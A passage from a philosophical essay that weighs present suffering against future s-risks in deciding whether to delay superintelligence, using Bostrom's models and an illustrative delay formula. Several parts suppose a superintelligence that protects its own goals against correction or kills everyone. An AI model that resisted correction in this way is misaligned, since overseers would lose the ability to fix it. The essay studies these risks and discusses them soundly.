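A supporter of a moratorium has replied to Vinding that s-risks caused by AI are more urgent than those caused by humans. A superintelligence would be far more powerful than humanity, so the s-risks it caused would be on a much larger scale. This is a strong point about people today, who without superintelligence could do terrible things on Earth but could not soon fill a galaxy with suffering minds. In a human-controlled future, however, people would have superintelligence, and the suffering they could cause would be limited by the same physics. The reply therefore supports preventing anyone from building superintelligence for a long time much more than it supports a ten-year delay followed by a superintelligence under human control.

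### Could delay entrench poor human values?

Barnett has also argued that delay might favour the worse set of values. He says that nobody has good evidence about what values future AIs will have, and that they might turn out morally better than humans. In that case, a delay that let people impose their own values more firmly would lock in worse values than the AIs would have developed by default. He argues that even a small risk of this could justify speed, just as a small risk of catastrophe is supposed to justify delay. He concludes that the long-term arguments cancel out, and that people should decide by effects they can estimate with some confidence, above all the effects on people alive today. He thinks these effects favour faster AI.

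He criticises a utilitarian argument that counts happiness as well as suffering, and he accepts that someone could consistently favour delay to prevent immense suffering. His challenge is still a good one for suffering-focused views, because advocates of delay need evidence that more human influence would make the outcome better, and the record on factory farming gives some reason to doubt that it would.

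But the evidence favours delay slightly more than he suggests. AI systems learn from human writing, and tests show that current language models absorb human attitudes to animals unless someone trains or instructs them otherwise. Faster AI might therefore also entrench poor human values, with less time for anyone to notice. It would also be much easier to end a pause than to correct a superintelligence that protects its own goals, unless the pause depends on a government that nobody can remove.

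Considering only present effects doesn't settle the question for suffering-focused views either. Barnett favours speed because of its benefits to living people, such as longer and healthier lives. But farmed animals account for most of the pain in the yearly totals, and earlier AI could reduce that pain or add to it.

### A checklist for a particular delay

These arguments identify features to look for in a proposal, but they don't settle whether delay in general would make the values better or worse. Some features matter more than others. If only the most careful developers stop, the other features will hardly matter, because someone else will choose the values. Even if nearly all developers stop, the delay will do little good if researchers spend it making AI better at obeying people who do not care about suffering.

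| Feature | A delay is more likely to help if | It is more likely to harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All leading developers and their governments take part | Only the most careful developers stop |
| Rivalry | The participants agree how to restart without a race | Laggards catch up and everyone sprints at the end |
| Hardware | Limits also cover chips and data centres | Unused computing power accumulates |
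| Military projects | The same rules and inspections apply to them | Governments exempt them |
| Use of the time | Researchers work on near misses, threats and digital suffering | Alignment work gets only as far as almost-right goals |
| Values of those in charge | They are willing to protect animals and digital minds at some sacrifice | Power passes to indifferent or vengeful people |
| Enforcement | Inspectors have narrow powers, and others can remove them | A new authority answers to nobody |
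| Length | It allows time to finish specific safeguards | It has no link to any task, or drifts on by default |
| Restart | The conditions include safeguards against s-risks | Human control is the only condition |
| Wider conditions | Peace and trade continue | The delay brings on a slump or a cold war |

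## Weighing ongoing against future suffering with numbers

Comparing ongoing suffering with an s-risk requires a common unit and an estimate of how much each year of delay changes the risk. Most published calculations about delay measure lives or years of life. Two by Bostrom show how much the result depends on whose lives count. One supports delays of millions of years, while the other often supports launching superintelligence despite a high risk that it kills everyone.

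### From lost lives to lasting suffering

In 2003 Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay takes up very little of the time available. If a civilisation could fill a billion years with worthwhile lives, raising the probability that it exists by one percentage point is worth 1 percent of those years, or 10 million years of such lives.

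If uncreated happy lives are no loss, only half of this argument holds. Extinction would then not count as losing a billion years of value, but changing the probability of a very long future, including a bad one, would still matter far more than changing when it starts. Suppose an s-risk would bring a billion years of suffering at just today's yearly rate. Making it one percentage point less likely would prevent 10 million years of suffering at that rate in expectation, whereas a ten-year delay would add at most ten years' worth.

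Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist now, or will exist whatever we do, matter. He concluded that anyone who holds this view has to balance safety against speed, because people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper works out this balance for existing people. The 97 percent threshold comes from its simplest model, which compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. A more general version allows life to become better as well as longer. Launching now is better for existing people if:

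x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If people have 40 years of life remaining before the launch and 1,400 after, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If quality stays the same, the threshold for x is 97 percent. This result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If a successful launch raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

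Since people may be able to choose when to launch, Bostrom adds safety research that removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, the delay that gives existing people the most years of life is:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm, and a negative result means that launching at once is best. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and 1.7 years if it removes nine tenths. If it removes only a hundredth, no delay is worthwhile, because people die of other causes faster than the launch becomes safer. After a 9.4-year delay, the launch would still have a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

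Small changes in the assumptions can reverse these results. In the tables in Bostrom's paper, when research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. Doubling the quality of life after the launch then brings the best delay back to zero.

Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. He argues that it favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Many of them also cannot wait, such as someone with terminal cancer who would die before a cure arrived in nine years. He discusses one exception, the idea that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. That would give more weight to the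 young, who have more time to wait. He rejects the idea because old age is unattractive largely due to illness, which superintelligence might cure.

Gloor's essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* lists prioritarianism among the views that may give priority to preventing very bad futures, which seems to favour delay. The difference comes from whom each author counts. The worst-off beings in Bostrom's model are living people. If future minds count too, the worst-off may be digital workers that a badly designed AI creates, and an early launch would endanger them. Farmed animals are also missing from the model, though they are among the worst-off beings alive.

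Including fates worse than death lowers the threshold quickly. Suppose, as an illustration, that failure leaves each person with a fate that is as bad as V years of ordinary life are good. Launching now then beats never launching only if:

x < (1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + V)

This is the familiar 97 percent when V is zero, but it falls to about 9 percent when V is 14,000 and to less than 0.1 percent when V is 1.4 million. The 97 percent figure therefore has little relevance for anyone whose main worry is extreme suffering.

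### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), criticises Bostrom for counting only existing people and for largely ignoring what they want apart from their own well-being. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A vote would protect people who fear extinction, but animals and future digital minds could not take part.

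A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a very slim chance of immortality. Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model would justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable.

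Bostrom has also said that he does not consider his focus on existing people correct, only a possible part of a more complex view. This does not satisfy Häggström, because policymakers could act on the conclusion even if Bostrom disowns it. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely as a case for developing AI quickly, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

These are good objections to using the paper as a guide to policy, but they do not refute its main point that delaying AI harms some individuals.

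### Business as usual and astronomical suffering

Gloor compares two kinds of future and supposes that each has a 10 percent chance. Under "business as usual", life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is today, with extreme poverty, disease and factory farms. Under "astronomical suffering", space settlement produces a vast population of minds with little or no happiness. Nine tenths of them suffer at medium intensity, and the rest suffer strongly or unbearably. Gloor argues that making astronomical suffering one percentage point less likely would prevent far more suffering than turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise.

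Let one unit be all the suffering in a business-as-usual future, and suppose the astronomical future contains R units. Creating paradise in 10 percent of futures prevents 0.1 units in expectation. Shifting one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual prevents 0.01 × (R − 1) units. The two are equal when R is 11. If R is a million, the one-point shift prevents about 100,000 times as much suffering as the 10 percent chance of paradise.

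The comparison overstates the ongoing suffering that a delay would add, because Gloor assumes that both futures last equally long. Business as usual could therefore mean millions of years of factory farming, while a ten-year delay prolongs it by ten years at most. But Gloor also assumes that somebody can reduce the risk by a percentage point. His comparison shows how valuable that reduction would be, without giving evidence that a delay would achieve it.

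### A delay formula for suffering-focused views

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. It measures all suffering in years of today's ongoing suffering:

expected suffering = f × t + p(t) × S

Here t is the length of the delay in years and f is the relief share. S is the size of the bad outcome, so an S of 10,000 means as much suffering as 10,000 years at today's rate. The probability of that outcome, p(t), starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r:

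p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

The unit comes from "Counting the suffering that continues during a delay", f from "How much of that suffering earlier AI would end", p₀ and S from "How badly chosen values could cause suffering on an astronomical scale", and r from "Whether delay would make the values better or worse".

Another year of delay adds f to the total and removes about r × p(t) × S. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more than it adds. Setting the two equal gives:

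best delay = (1/r) × ln(r × p₀ × S / f)

If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. Suppose p₀ is 1 percent, r is 5 percent a year and f is 0.5. This relief share is fairly favourable to early AI, since the middle estimates for the different kinds of ongoing suffering ranged from 10 to 30 percent. The results depend on S as follows, with all suffering in years at today's rate:

| Size of the bad outcome (S) | Expected suffering without delay | With a ten-year delay | Best delay | Expected suffering with the best delay |
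|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 0 years | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 66 | 46 years | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 6,070 | 138 years | 79 |

A ten-year delay does slightly more harm than good when S is 1,000, but is beneficial on balance once S exceeds about 1,270. Each further tenfold increase in S lengthens the best delay by 46 years, because the best delay depends on the logarithm of S.

An outcome with only 1,000 years' worth of today's suffering would hardly count as an s-risk. The solar-powered computers in Tomasik's example would contain about 2,000 times as much suffering as there is on Earth, so they would reach an S of 10,000 in five years and a million in 500. On this calculation, someone who takes s-risks seriously and accepts the other inputs should therefore favour a delay.

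As in Bostrom's model, a slow decline in the risk can justify a very long delay, but an even slower decline justifies none. With S at 10,000 and the other inputs unchanged, the best delay is zero if r is half a percent a year or less, 69 years if r is 1 percent, and 18 years if r is 20 percent.

### How easily the answer changes sign

The formula assumes that delay reduces the risk, which is the most disputed part of the whole question. To see how much depends on it, suppose S is a million and a one-year delay will change the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but nobody knows in which direction. A change of that size prevents or causes 1,000 years' worth of today's suffering in expectation. The relief lost during the year is worth only 0.5. If c is the credence (the degree of confidence, as a probability) that delay reduces the risk, then delay is better when:

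c × 1,000 − (1 − c) × 1,000 > 0.5

The break-even credence is 50.025 percent. Someone should delay at 50.1 percent confidence but not at 50 percent, though nobody can judge such a question that precisely. Tomasik guessed that the chance of faster technology increasing suffering in the far future was exactly 50 percent. If someone's credence about delaying AI were also 50 percent, a year of delay would look worse than no delay, but only by half a year's worth of today's suffering.

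The suffering of all the animals and patients during the delay raises the break-even credence by only 0.025 percentage points. The effect is larger if the bad outcome is smaller. With the same 0.1-point change in risk, the break-even credence is 52.5 percent when S is 10,000 and 75 percent when S is 1,000. Someone who thinks the worst plausible outcomes are no worse than this can reasonably demand good evidence before accepting a delay.

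When S is a million, a moderate change in credence has a large effect. At a credence of 60 percent, the one-year delay prevents about 200 years' worth of today's suffering in expectation, and at 40 percent it causes about the same amount. Two people who agree about everything else could each regard the other's policy as a disaster because their rough guesses at this credence differ.

The break-even credence is also close to 50 percent only because the possible harm and benefit are the same size. If delay either reduces the risk by 5 percent a year or increases it by 5 percent a year, a starting risk of 1 percent becomes either 0.61 or 1.65 percent after ten years. The increase is larger than the reduction, so the break-even credence for a ten-year delay is about 62 percent. Using an average r of zero in the formula would hide this difference.

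When it is this uncertain whether a delay would reduce or increase suffering, finding out is very valuable. Suppose someone with a credence of 50 percent could learn the truth before deciding. Half the time they would choose the delay and prevent almost 1,000 years' worth of today's suffering, and the rest of the time they would avoid a harmful delay. In expectation, the information would prevent about 500 years' worth of today's suffering, far more than the relief lost in a year.

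Bostrom reaches the related conclusion that, if safety tests can provide new information about a system's risk, it is better to follow a rule that responds to the results than to choose a launch date in advance. He notes that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on what they learn. A suffering-focused rule might be to continue a delay only while there is evidence that it is making s-risks less likely. Tests for extinction risk might not provide the evidence this rule would require about such things as near misses and the treatment of digital minds.

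### What the inputs conceal

A best delay of 138 years is suspect because it requires researchers and institutions to keep removing about 5 percent of the remaining risk every year for more than a century. Bostrom expects the fastest progress to last only weeks or months once the real system is available, followed by about a year of fast progress and eventually very slow progress. If the risk of a bad outcome declines by 5 percent a year for ten years and then stops declining, the best delay is ten years for any S above about 1,650. How long the delay continues to reduce risk can therefore matter more than the exact size of the catastrophe.

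Even people who work closely on AI safety disagree about how fast risk would fall. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) interprets Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, as believing that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, probably with international coordination because China is not that far behind. Both are discussing AI risks in general, so neither view provides a value of r for s-risks.

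The formula also leaves out dangers during the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses to do safety research. The pause stops the dangers of moving to more capable systems, but the laboratory's existing systems remain dangerous. An extra month is worthwhile only if it reduces later danger by more than the danger these systems pose during that month. The simplest version of the model assumes that the laboratory then resumes the path it would have followed without the pause. That assumption fails if computing power grows in the meantime, because the laboratory restarts with more of it.

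Suppose the suffering-focused formula includes a similar term, so that each year of waiting brings a 0.01 percent chance of a war or tyranny that leads to an equally bad outcome. With S at a million, the best delay falls from 138 years to 32. If the chance is 0.05 percent a year, the best delay is zero, however large S is. The danger and the benefit of waiting both grow in proportion to S, so a larger catastrophe no longer strengthens the case for delay. If a larger S always means a longer delay in a calculation, the calculation has probably left out this danger.

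The starting risk, p₀, includes both causes that delay could affect and causes that it could not. Suppose half of the 1 percent comes from cruelty or indifference that would not change during the delay. When S is a million, the best delay is still 124 years, but the expected suffering after it is about 5,070 years' worth instead of 79. So even a long best delay may not remove most of the danger.

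The relief share, f, is an average over very different beings. If chickens account for most of today's suffering, f depends mainly on how AI would affect farms, but if human pain has much more weight, it depends mainly on how AI would affect medicine. When f is negative, the formula is undefined, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Waiting is then always better in the model, since each year of delay reduces both ongoing suffering and the risk. This conclusion assumes that AI would make present suffering worse for as long as the delay lasts.

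S and f are also easy to measure in inconsistent units. Suppose S is a million when "today's suffering" covers only humans and farmed animals, and including wild animals makes today's total a hundred times larger. The same bad outcome then has an S of 10,000. If AI would do nothing for wild animals, f falls from 0.5 to 0.005. With both changes, the best delay remains 138 years, as it should, because only the unit has changed. Changing only S would wrongly reduce it to 46 years, and changing only f would wrongly increase it to 230.

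S may be an average of outcomes of very different severity. If there is a 99 percent chance that a bad outcome has an S of 10,000 and a 1 percent chance that it has an S of 100 million, the average is about a million. Nearly all of that average comes from the rare extreme case, so it doesn't describe a typical catastrophe. If repeating the calculation without that case changes the result completely, the decision depends on whether to trust expected values when tiny probabilities dominate them, and suffering-focused views differ on this.

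Repeating the calculation during the delay is another way to check whether the risk is falling as assumed. If it is, the remaining delay should shorten by a year with each year that passes, so a 46-year delay should have 36 years left after ten. If the calculation still gives 46 years after ten years of waiting, and the other inputs are unchanged, the risk has not fallen at all. Bostrom compares the danger of endless postponement to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting it off because the water is cold.

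## Where suffering-focused views disagree about delay

The delay formula adds up suffering across beings and centuries, then multiplies the total by probabilities. Some suffering-focused views reject the adding and others reject the multiplying, so people who accept the same estimates can still disagree about delay.

### Views that add up suffering

Strict negative utilitarians consider an hour of agony equally bad whenever it happens. Future victims could vastly outnumber present ones, so strict negative utilitarians should support a delay if it would probably make s-risks less likely or less severe, and oppose it otherwise.

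Negative-leaning consequentialists also add up suffering, but they count the happy lives a delay makes possible as a benefit. Suppose a delay raises the chance that humanity survives to settle space from 80 to 85 percent. The settled future contains 1,000 units of happiness, and the delay reduces the suffering in it from 10 units to 9.5. Assume for now that there is no suffering if humanity dies out. Expected happiness rises by 50 units, but expected suffering also rises, from 8 units to 8.075, because the settled future is more likely to happen. A strict negative utilitarian would oppose this delay. Someone who counts suffering 100 times as heavily as happiness would support it, as would anyone using a weight below about 667 (50 ÷ 0.075). If the delay instead reduced the suffering to 9 units, expected suffering would fall to 7.65 and both would support it.

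Critics often complain that such reasoning treats people in agony today as negligible. Someone who adds up suffering can reply that present victims count in full and that future victims are just as real. This answers the charge of callousness well, but it leaves a question about uncertainty, because present victims certainly exist, while the number of future victims comes from multiplying several guesses.

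### Lexical and threshold views

A lexical view ranks extreme suffering above everything else, but that doesn't settle how to choose between extreme suffering now and extreme suffering later. S-risks involve some of the worst suffering imaginable, which may give such a view a reason to favour delay, but extreme suffering also exists now. Broilers alone endure roughly 700 million hours of excruciating pain a year, and many people die in agony without morphine. A delay could prolong some of this to reduce the risk of far more.

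Most people with lexical views would presumably compare amounts of extreme suffering, so they would use the delay formula again but count only that suffering. Broilers spend far less time in excruciating pain than in disabling pain, so a future full of agony would equal many more years of today's burden. The relief share also needs a new estimate, because an AI that cured many chronic illnesses might do little about the worst pain.

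If a threshold view sets its threshold at a total amount of suffering, the world may already have passed it. No amount of happiness could then outweigh further suffering, with or without a delay, and the view would give the same advice as a strict one.

Any sharp line between extreme and lesser suffering has strange consequences. If the line is at 9 on a ten-point scale, one minute of pain at 9 is worse than a million years at 8.9. A slightly higher chance of that one minute would then justify rejecting a policy that ended extreme poverty. Knutsson and Vinding suggest a less arbitrary line, based on the victim's own judgement that the suffering is unbearable and that nothing could make up for it. They extend the same concern to victims who cannot form such a judgement, including animals. This explains why there might be a line, but someone else still has to guess which chickens or digital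 minds suffer badly enough to cross it.

### Existing victims and the worst off

Contractualism, the view that people should act in ways they can justify to each person affected, gives more weight to relief now. In a series of reports on setting priorities under uncertainty, Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism favours the surest global health spending over work on existential risk, and probably over most work on animals, even if these alternatives have higher expected value.

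Contractualists usually compare individual claims one at a time. Suppose earlier AI has a 30 percent chance of ending a patient's agony, but also gives each of 10¹⁶ future minds a 0.1 percent chance of equally bad agony. Adding up the harm gives 10¹³ expected victims, which far outweighs the benefit to the patient. A contractualist instead compares the patient's 30 percent chance of relief with each future mind's 0.1 percent chance of agony, so the patient has the stronger claim.

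These views therefore lean against delay, but less than one might expect, because few of today's victims would benefit from earlier AI. A conventional broiler lives for 42 days, so a technology that arrives in 2030 could not help any broiler alive now. Many people who are gravely ill today will also die before then. Anyone who counts only existing beings must leave out most of the ongoing suffering in the yearly totals. People alive today could also become victims of a badly designed AI, which is a reason for delay.

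Bostrom's prioritarian case for an early launch gives priority to the worst off among existing people and leaves out future digital minds. The case would be weaker if it gave priority to the worst off whenever they live.

Ignoring future victims altogether is hard to defend. Someone who hides a bomb with a hundred-year timer in a school wrongs the children it kills, even though none of them had been born when it was hidden. A contractualist can accept this by giving everyone who might exist a claim proportional to the risk they face. The size of the future population then matters less than the share of it that would suffer. In Gloor's astronomical scenario, every mind suffers to some degree, so each would have a strong complaint against a policy that made that future likely.

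### Causing suffering and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to fail to pull someone out. On a view that accepts this distinction, a company causes suffering if it launches an AI that runs on subprograms that suffer, but at most fails to relieve suffering if it declines to build a useful but dangerous AI. On this view, the company should wait even if launching would lead to the same expected amount of suffering.

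Knutsson and Vinding describe a strict rule of this kind that the philosopher Ohlsson proposed in 1979. The rule forbids obtaining benefits for people with acceptable lives at the expense of someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. It appears to rule out gambling with s-risks so that healthy people can live longer. It less clearly rules out the same gamble for the sake of patients in agony, because they do not have acceptable lives.

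A government that imposes a delay is in a different position from a company that chooses to wait, because the government stops other people from helping. Blocking an ambulance seems more like causing harm than failing to call one does. If a laboratory had an AI that could end untreated cancer pain and the police shut it down, patients could reasonably blame the government for the pain that followed. Their complaint would be weaker if the relief were only a distant possibility, or if the AI were very dangerous, just as it can be right to stop an ambulance whose brakes have failed. Farmed animals have less of a case against the government on this view, since farmers and their customers would still be causing the suffering.

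Critics object that the distinction between causing severe suffering and failing to prevent it makes no difference to the victim. Knutsson and Vinding themselves call both grave moral failures, but a defender can agree and still think causing it is worse. A rule against causing suffering also has a practical justification, since people who stand to gain from building an AI are likely to underestimate its dangers.

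The rule can't be absolute, however, because almost any action, including driving to work, has some chance of causing agony. Defenders of the rule have to say how much risk is acceptable, and a 2 percent chance of an s-risk would be far too high by almost any standard.

### Should strict negative utilitarians welcome extinction?

In 1955 the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem that his own moral theory, on which no good can make up for certain evils, seemed to recommend killing everyone. R. N. Smart made the same argument against negative utilitarianism in English in 1958. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), it is now the most common objection to that view. Applied to AI, the objection is that strict negative utilitarians should welcome a superintelligence that kills everyone, and should therefore oppose delay.

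This assumes that such an AI would end suffering. Knutsson points out that AI differs from other possible causes of extinction because it might expand into space for resources and create far more sentient beings than it killed. Suppose that life on Earth would otherwise suffer at today's rate for another million years, and that an AI that killed everyone might create a billion years' worth of today's suffering. Extinction would then increase expected suffering if the chance of the AI doing so were above 0.1 percent. That threshold would be higher if survivors might also spread suffering through space. Tomasik's nearly even odds between human-controlled and uncontrolled AI suggest that a strict negative utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer either.

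Extinction might not reduce suffering even without an expanding AI. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, with nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, it could evolve again, or aliens might settle the regions of space that humans would have settled. On the other hand, extinction would prevent humans from spreading suffering to other planets. Knutsson lists such considerations on both sides and doesn't claim to know which are stronger.

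None of this resolves the purely hypothetical case in which someone could end all suffering for certain by killing everyone painlessly. Strict negative utilitarianism implies that this would be right. As Knutsson observes, the theory would still count the act as right if it had the best results, even if good people should train themselves never to consider such acts.

Knutsson's main defence is that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem. The philosopher Dale Jamieson discussed the argument in 1984 that a utilitarian could not object to killing everyone painlessly if equally happy people took their place. AI makes this less far-fetched. If a superintelligence could replace humanity with slightly happier digital minds, and nothing else were at stake, a traditional utilitarian would have to approve. Knutsson concludes that the objection is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism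 to negative utilitarianism.

He is right about those two theories, but anyone appalled by both can choose a view that includes rights forbidding the killing. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism, replacing its focus on suffering alone with a theory of needs that also covers autonomy. If people need to direct their own lives, killing them against their will is a serious harm even when it is painless.

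### Tiny probabilities of vast suffering

Anyone who maximises expected value has to accept that a large enough outcome can outweigh any improbability. Rethink Priorities illustrates the problem with a version of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger claims to have magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. If the reward is large enough, someone maximising expected value should hand over the wallet even though the stranger is almost certainly lying. Philosophers call this willingness to act on tiny probabilities of huge rewards "fanaticism".

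The case for delay can take the same form. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is only one in a billion, and a year of delay would remove a thousandth of it but leave half a year's worth of today's suffering unrelieved. The delay would be worthwhile if the s-risk outcome involved more than 500 billion years' worth of today's suffering. A million solar systems with computers like those in Tomasik's example would reach that total in 250 years. But a fanatical argument can support either side, depending on which possible disaster is larger, since there may also be a one-in-a-billion chance that delay leads to a tyranny that tortures digital minds forever.

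But some of the probabilities in the debate about s-risks are not tiny. If a treaty would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe, and governments often prepare for less likely events. A single person's chance of making the difference is much smaller. A campaigner who raises the treaty's chance of adoption by one in a million has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Worries about fanaticism are therefore a stronger objection to devoting one's life to the campaign than to the treaty.

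One could ignore probabilities below some limit, such as one in a million, but the result would then depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. A danger with a probability of ten in a million is above the limit, but if someone splits it into twenty equally likely scenarios, each is below the limit and the whole danger is ignored.

### Aversion to risk

Risk aversion is another way to depart from expected value. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three kinds, which affect a decision about delay differently.

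Risk-averse people give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. The philosopher Buchak formalises this by adjusting the probabilities, for example by squaring the probability of the better outcome. If the chance of avoiding an s-risk is 99 percent, squaring it gives 98.01 percent, so the s-risk gets a weight of 1.99 percent instead of 1 percent. If a delay raises the chance of avoiding it to 99.1 percent, the weight falls to about 1.79 percent. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points therefore counts about twice as much as it would without the adjustment. An equal increase in the risk would also count about twice as much, so risk aversion makes any effect of delay on s-risk matter more without showing whether delay is better.

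Other people mainly want to avoid making things worse themselves. Suppose they are 60 percent confident that the one-year delay described earlier would prevent 1,000 years' worth of today's suffering, and they think it would otherwise cause the same amount. If they give double weight to harm they cause, the delay's expected benefit of 200 years' worth becomes an expected loss of 200 (0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 2,000). With that weighting, they should support the delay only if they are more than two-thirds confident that it would prevent suffering.

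However, this result depends on what counts as doing nothing. For a legislator, it probably means letting development continue, while for a developer it means not launching. A developer with the same attitude should therefore launch only with more than two-thirds confidence that launching is better. When their confidence lies between the two thresholds, the legislator would not impose a delay, but the developer would delay.

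The third kind is an aversion to acting on probabilities that mostly reflect ignorance, such as the probability that delaying AI would reduce s-risks or the probability that speeding it up would. Someone with this aversion has reason to prefer policies with better-known effects, such as supplying morphine, to campaigning for or against delay.

### Are the long-run effects too unclear to count?

More radically, perhaps no one can assign these probabilities at all. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the indirect effects of our actions are both overwhelmingly important and inscrutable, and that this undermines many rankings of charitable causes. His argument uses the maximality rule, by which someone who cannot settle on one probability considers every reasonable one and prefers an option only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

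*A note against the maximality rule* (2026) applies the rule to an AI pause. If the reasonable probabilities that a pause would reduce existential risk run from 45 to 65 percent, a pause looks good at the top of the range and bad at the bottom, so the rule permits supporting it, opposing it or ignoring it. The paper's objection is that the rule's verdict depends only on the two ends of the range. For the one-year delay with 1,000 years' worth of suffering at stake, the expected result runs from 100 years' worth of harm to 300 years' worth of benefit. The verdict would be the same if the range ran from 300 years' worth of harm to 100 years' worth of benefit.

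DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, gives the most developed argument that we are in this position about everything. To prefer one action for the sake of all beings everywhere, we need some reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up every consequence, would prefer it too. Our picture of the consequences is too coarse to give us such a reason, because we can describe many possible consequences only vaguely and others have never occurred to us. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for others gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other, though he thinks rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide us.

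This argument seems to apply especially strongly to delay. Delay would affect which countries build AI, how much hardware they have, what people believe by then and whether there is a war in the meantime. Researchers have also kept finding considerations that reverse earlier conclusions. For example, progress in alignment seemed obviously good until they considered near misses, which made it seem possibly dangerous.

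DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to think they cancel out exactly and can be ignored. Discovering one unexpected danger of delay, for instance, should change our view of those we have not yet discovered. Others argue that our judgements need only be slightly better than chance to be useful. He answers that we have no direct evidence that they are even that good, because nobody can check a guess about the total consequences of an action. Success at forecasting the next few years is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting a civilisation run by superintelligence.

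In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni, who was one of the judges. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that none of the 76 essays significantly changed the judges' minds. Two of the winners, however, bear on delay.

Elliott Thornley argued that the maximality rule can still exclude some options. Suppose a full ban scores 100 under one reasonable set of probabilities and −100 under another, and full speed scores the reverse. A half-hearted pause scores −10 under both. Tossing a coin between the ban and full speed scores 0 under both, so it beats the half-hearted pause. The judge Jesse Clifton found this argument neat but thought it gave little support to the options that remain. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another that favours campaigning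 for a pause.

Vinding proposed replacing the rule's yes-or-no answers with degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If doing nothing has a value of 0 and the delay's value ranges from −100 to 300, the midpoint is 100 and the half-width is 200, so the delay is better to degree 0.5. A degree above 1 would mean that the ranges didn't overlap. Clifton doubted that anyone can locate the ends of such ranges well enough. If the lowest reasonable probability were 35 percent instead of 45, the range would run from −300 to 300 and the degree would fall to zero.

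Vinding's approach is more plausible than the maximality rule when the range is fairly well known, because it uses information that the rule leaves out. But for delay, moving one end of the range by ten percentage points removes the preference, and few people could confidently say where that end should be.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose acting under this uncertainty by "bracketing", or setting aside, the consequences one is clueless about and deciding on the rest. In the "bottom-up" version, one sets aside each individual for whom one cannot tell which option is better. In the "top-down" version, one looks for the largest groups for which one can tell which option is better overall. The two versions can favour different options. Unlike the top-down version, the bottom-up version can fail to favour an option whose total results are better however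 things turn out. Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future.

In a decision about delay, bracketing would probably exclude future digital minds. It might also exclude farmed animals, since estimates of how AI would affect them range from a large reduction in suffering to a large increase. This would mainly leave people with painful illnesses, for whom earlier AI looks beneficial in most estimates, which would count against delay. But the same AI might kill them, and if that danger is serious enough, bracketing could favour delay or give no answer for them either.

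Bracketing can also fail when the interests of two groups conflict. Suppose someone is confident that a delay would harm patients, and equally confident that it would spare shrimp from denser farms, but has no idea how to weigh a shrimp's pain against a person's. Considering only the patients favours not delaying, considering only the shrimp favours delaying, and considering both brings back the cluelessness. Another objection is that bracketing seems to solve the problem by ignoring most of what is at stake. Its defenders can answer that a benefit to a known person is a reason to act, and that ignorance about everyone else does not cancel it. This is persuasive when the known effects are clear, as with morphine, but much less so with a delay, whose effects even on living people are disputed.

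The table gives the verdict for each approach on the estimates used so far, along with what would change it.

| View or attitude | Verdict on delay | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Favours it if it probably reduces s-risks | Evidence that delay raises s-risks, or that the worst outcomes are fairly small |
| Negative-leaning consequentialism | As above, with extra credit if delay saves a happy future | A very heavy weight on suffering, if delay mainly makes a mixed future more likely |
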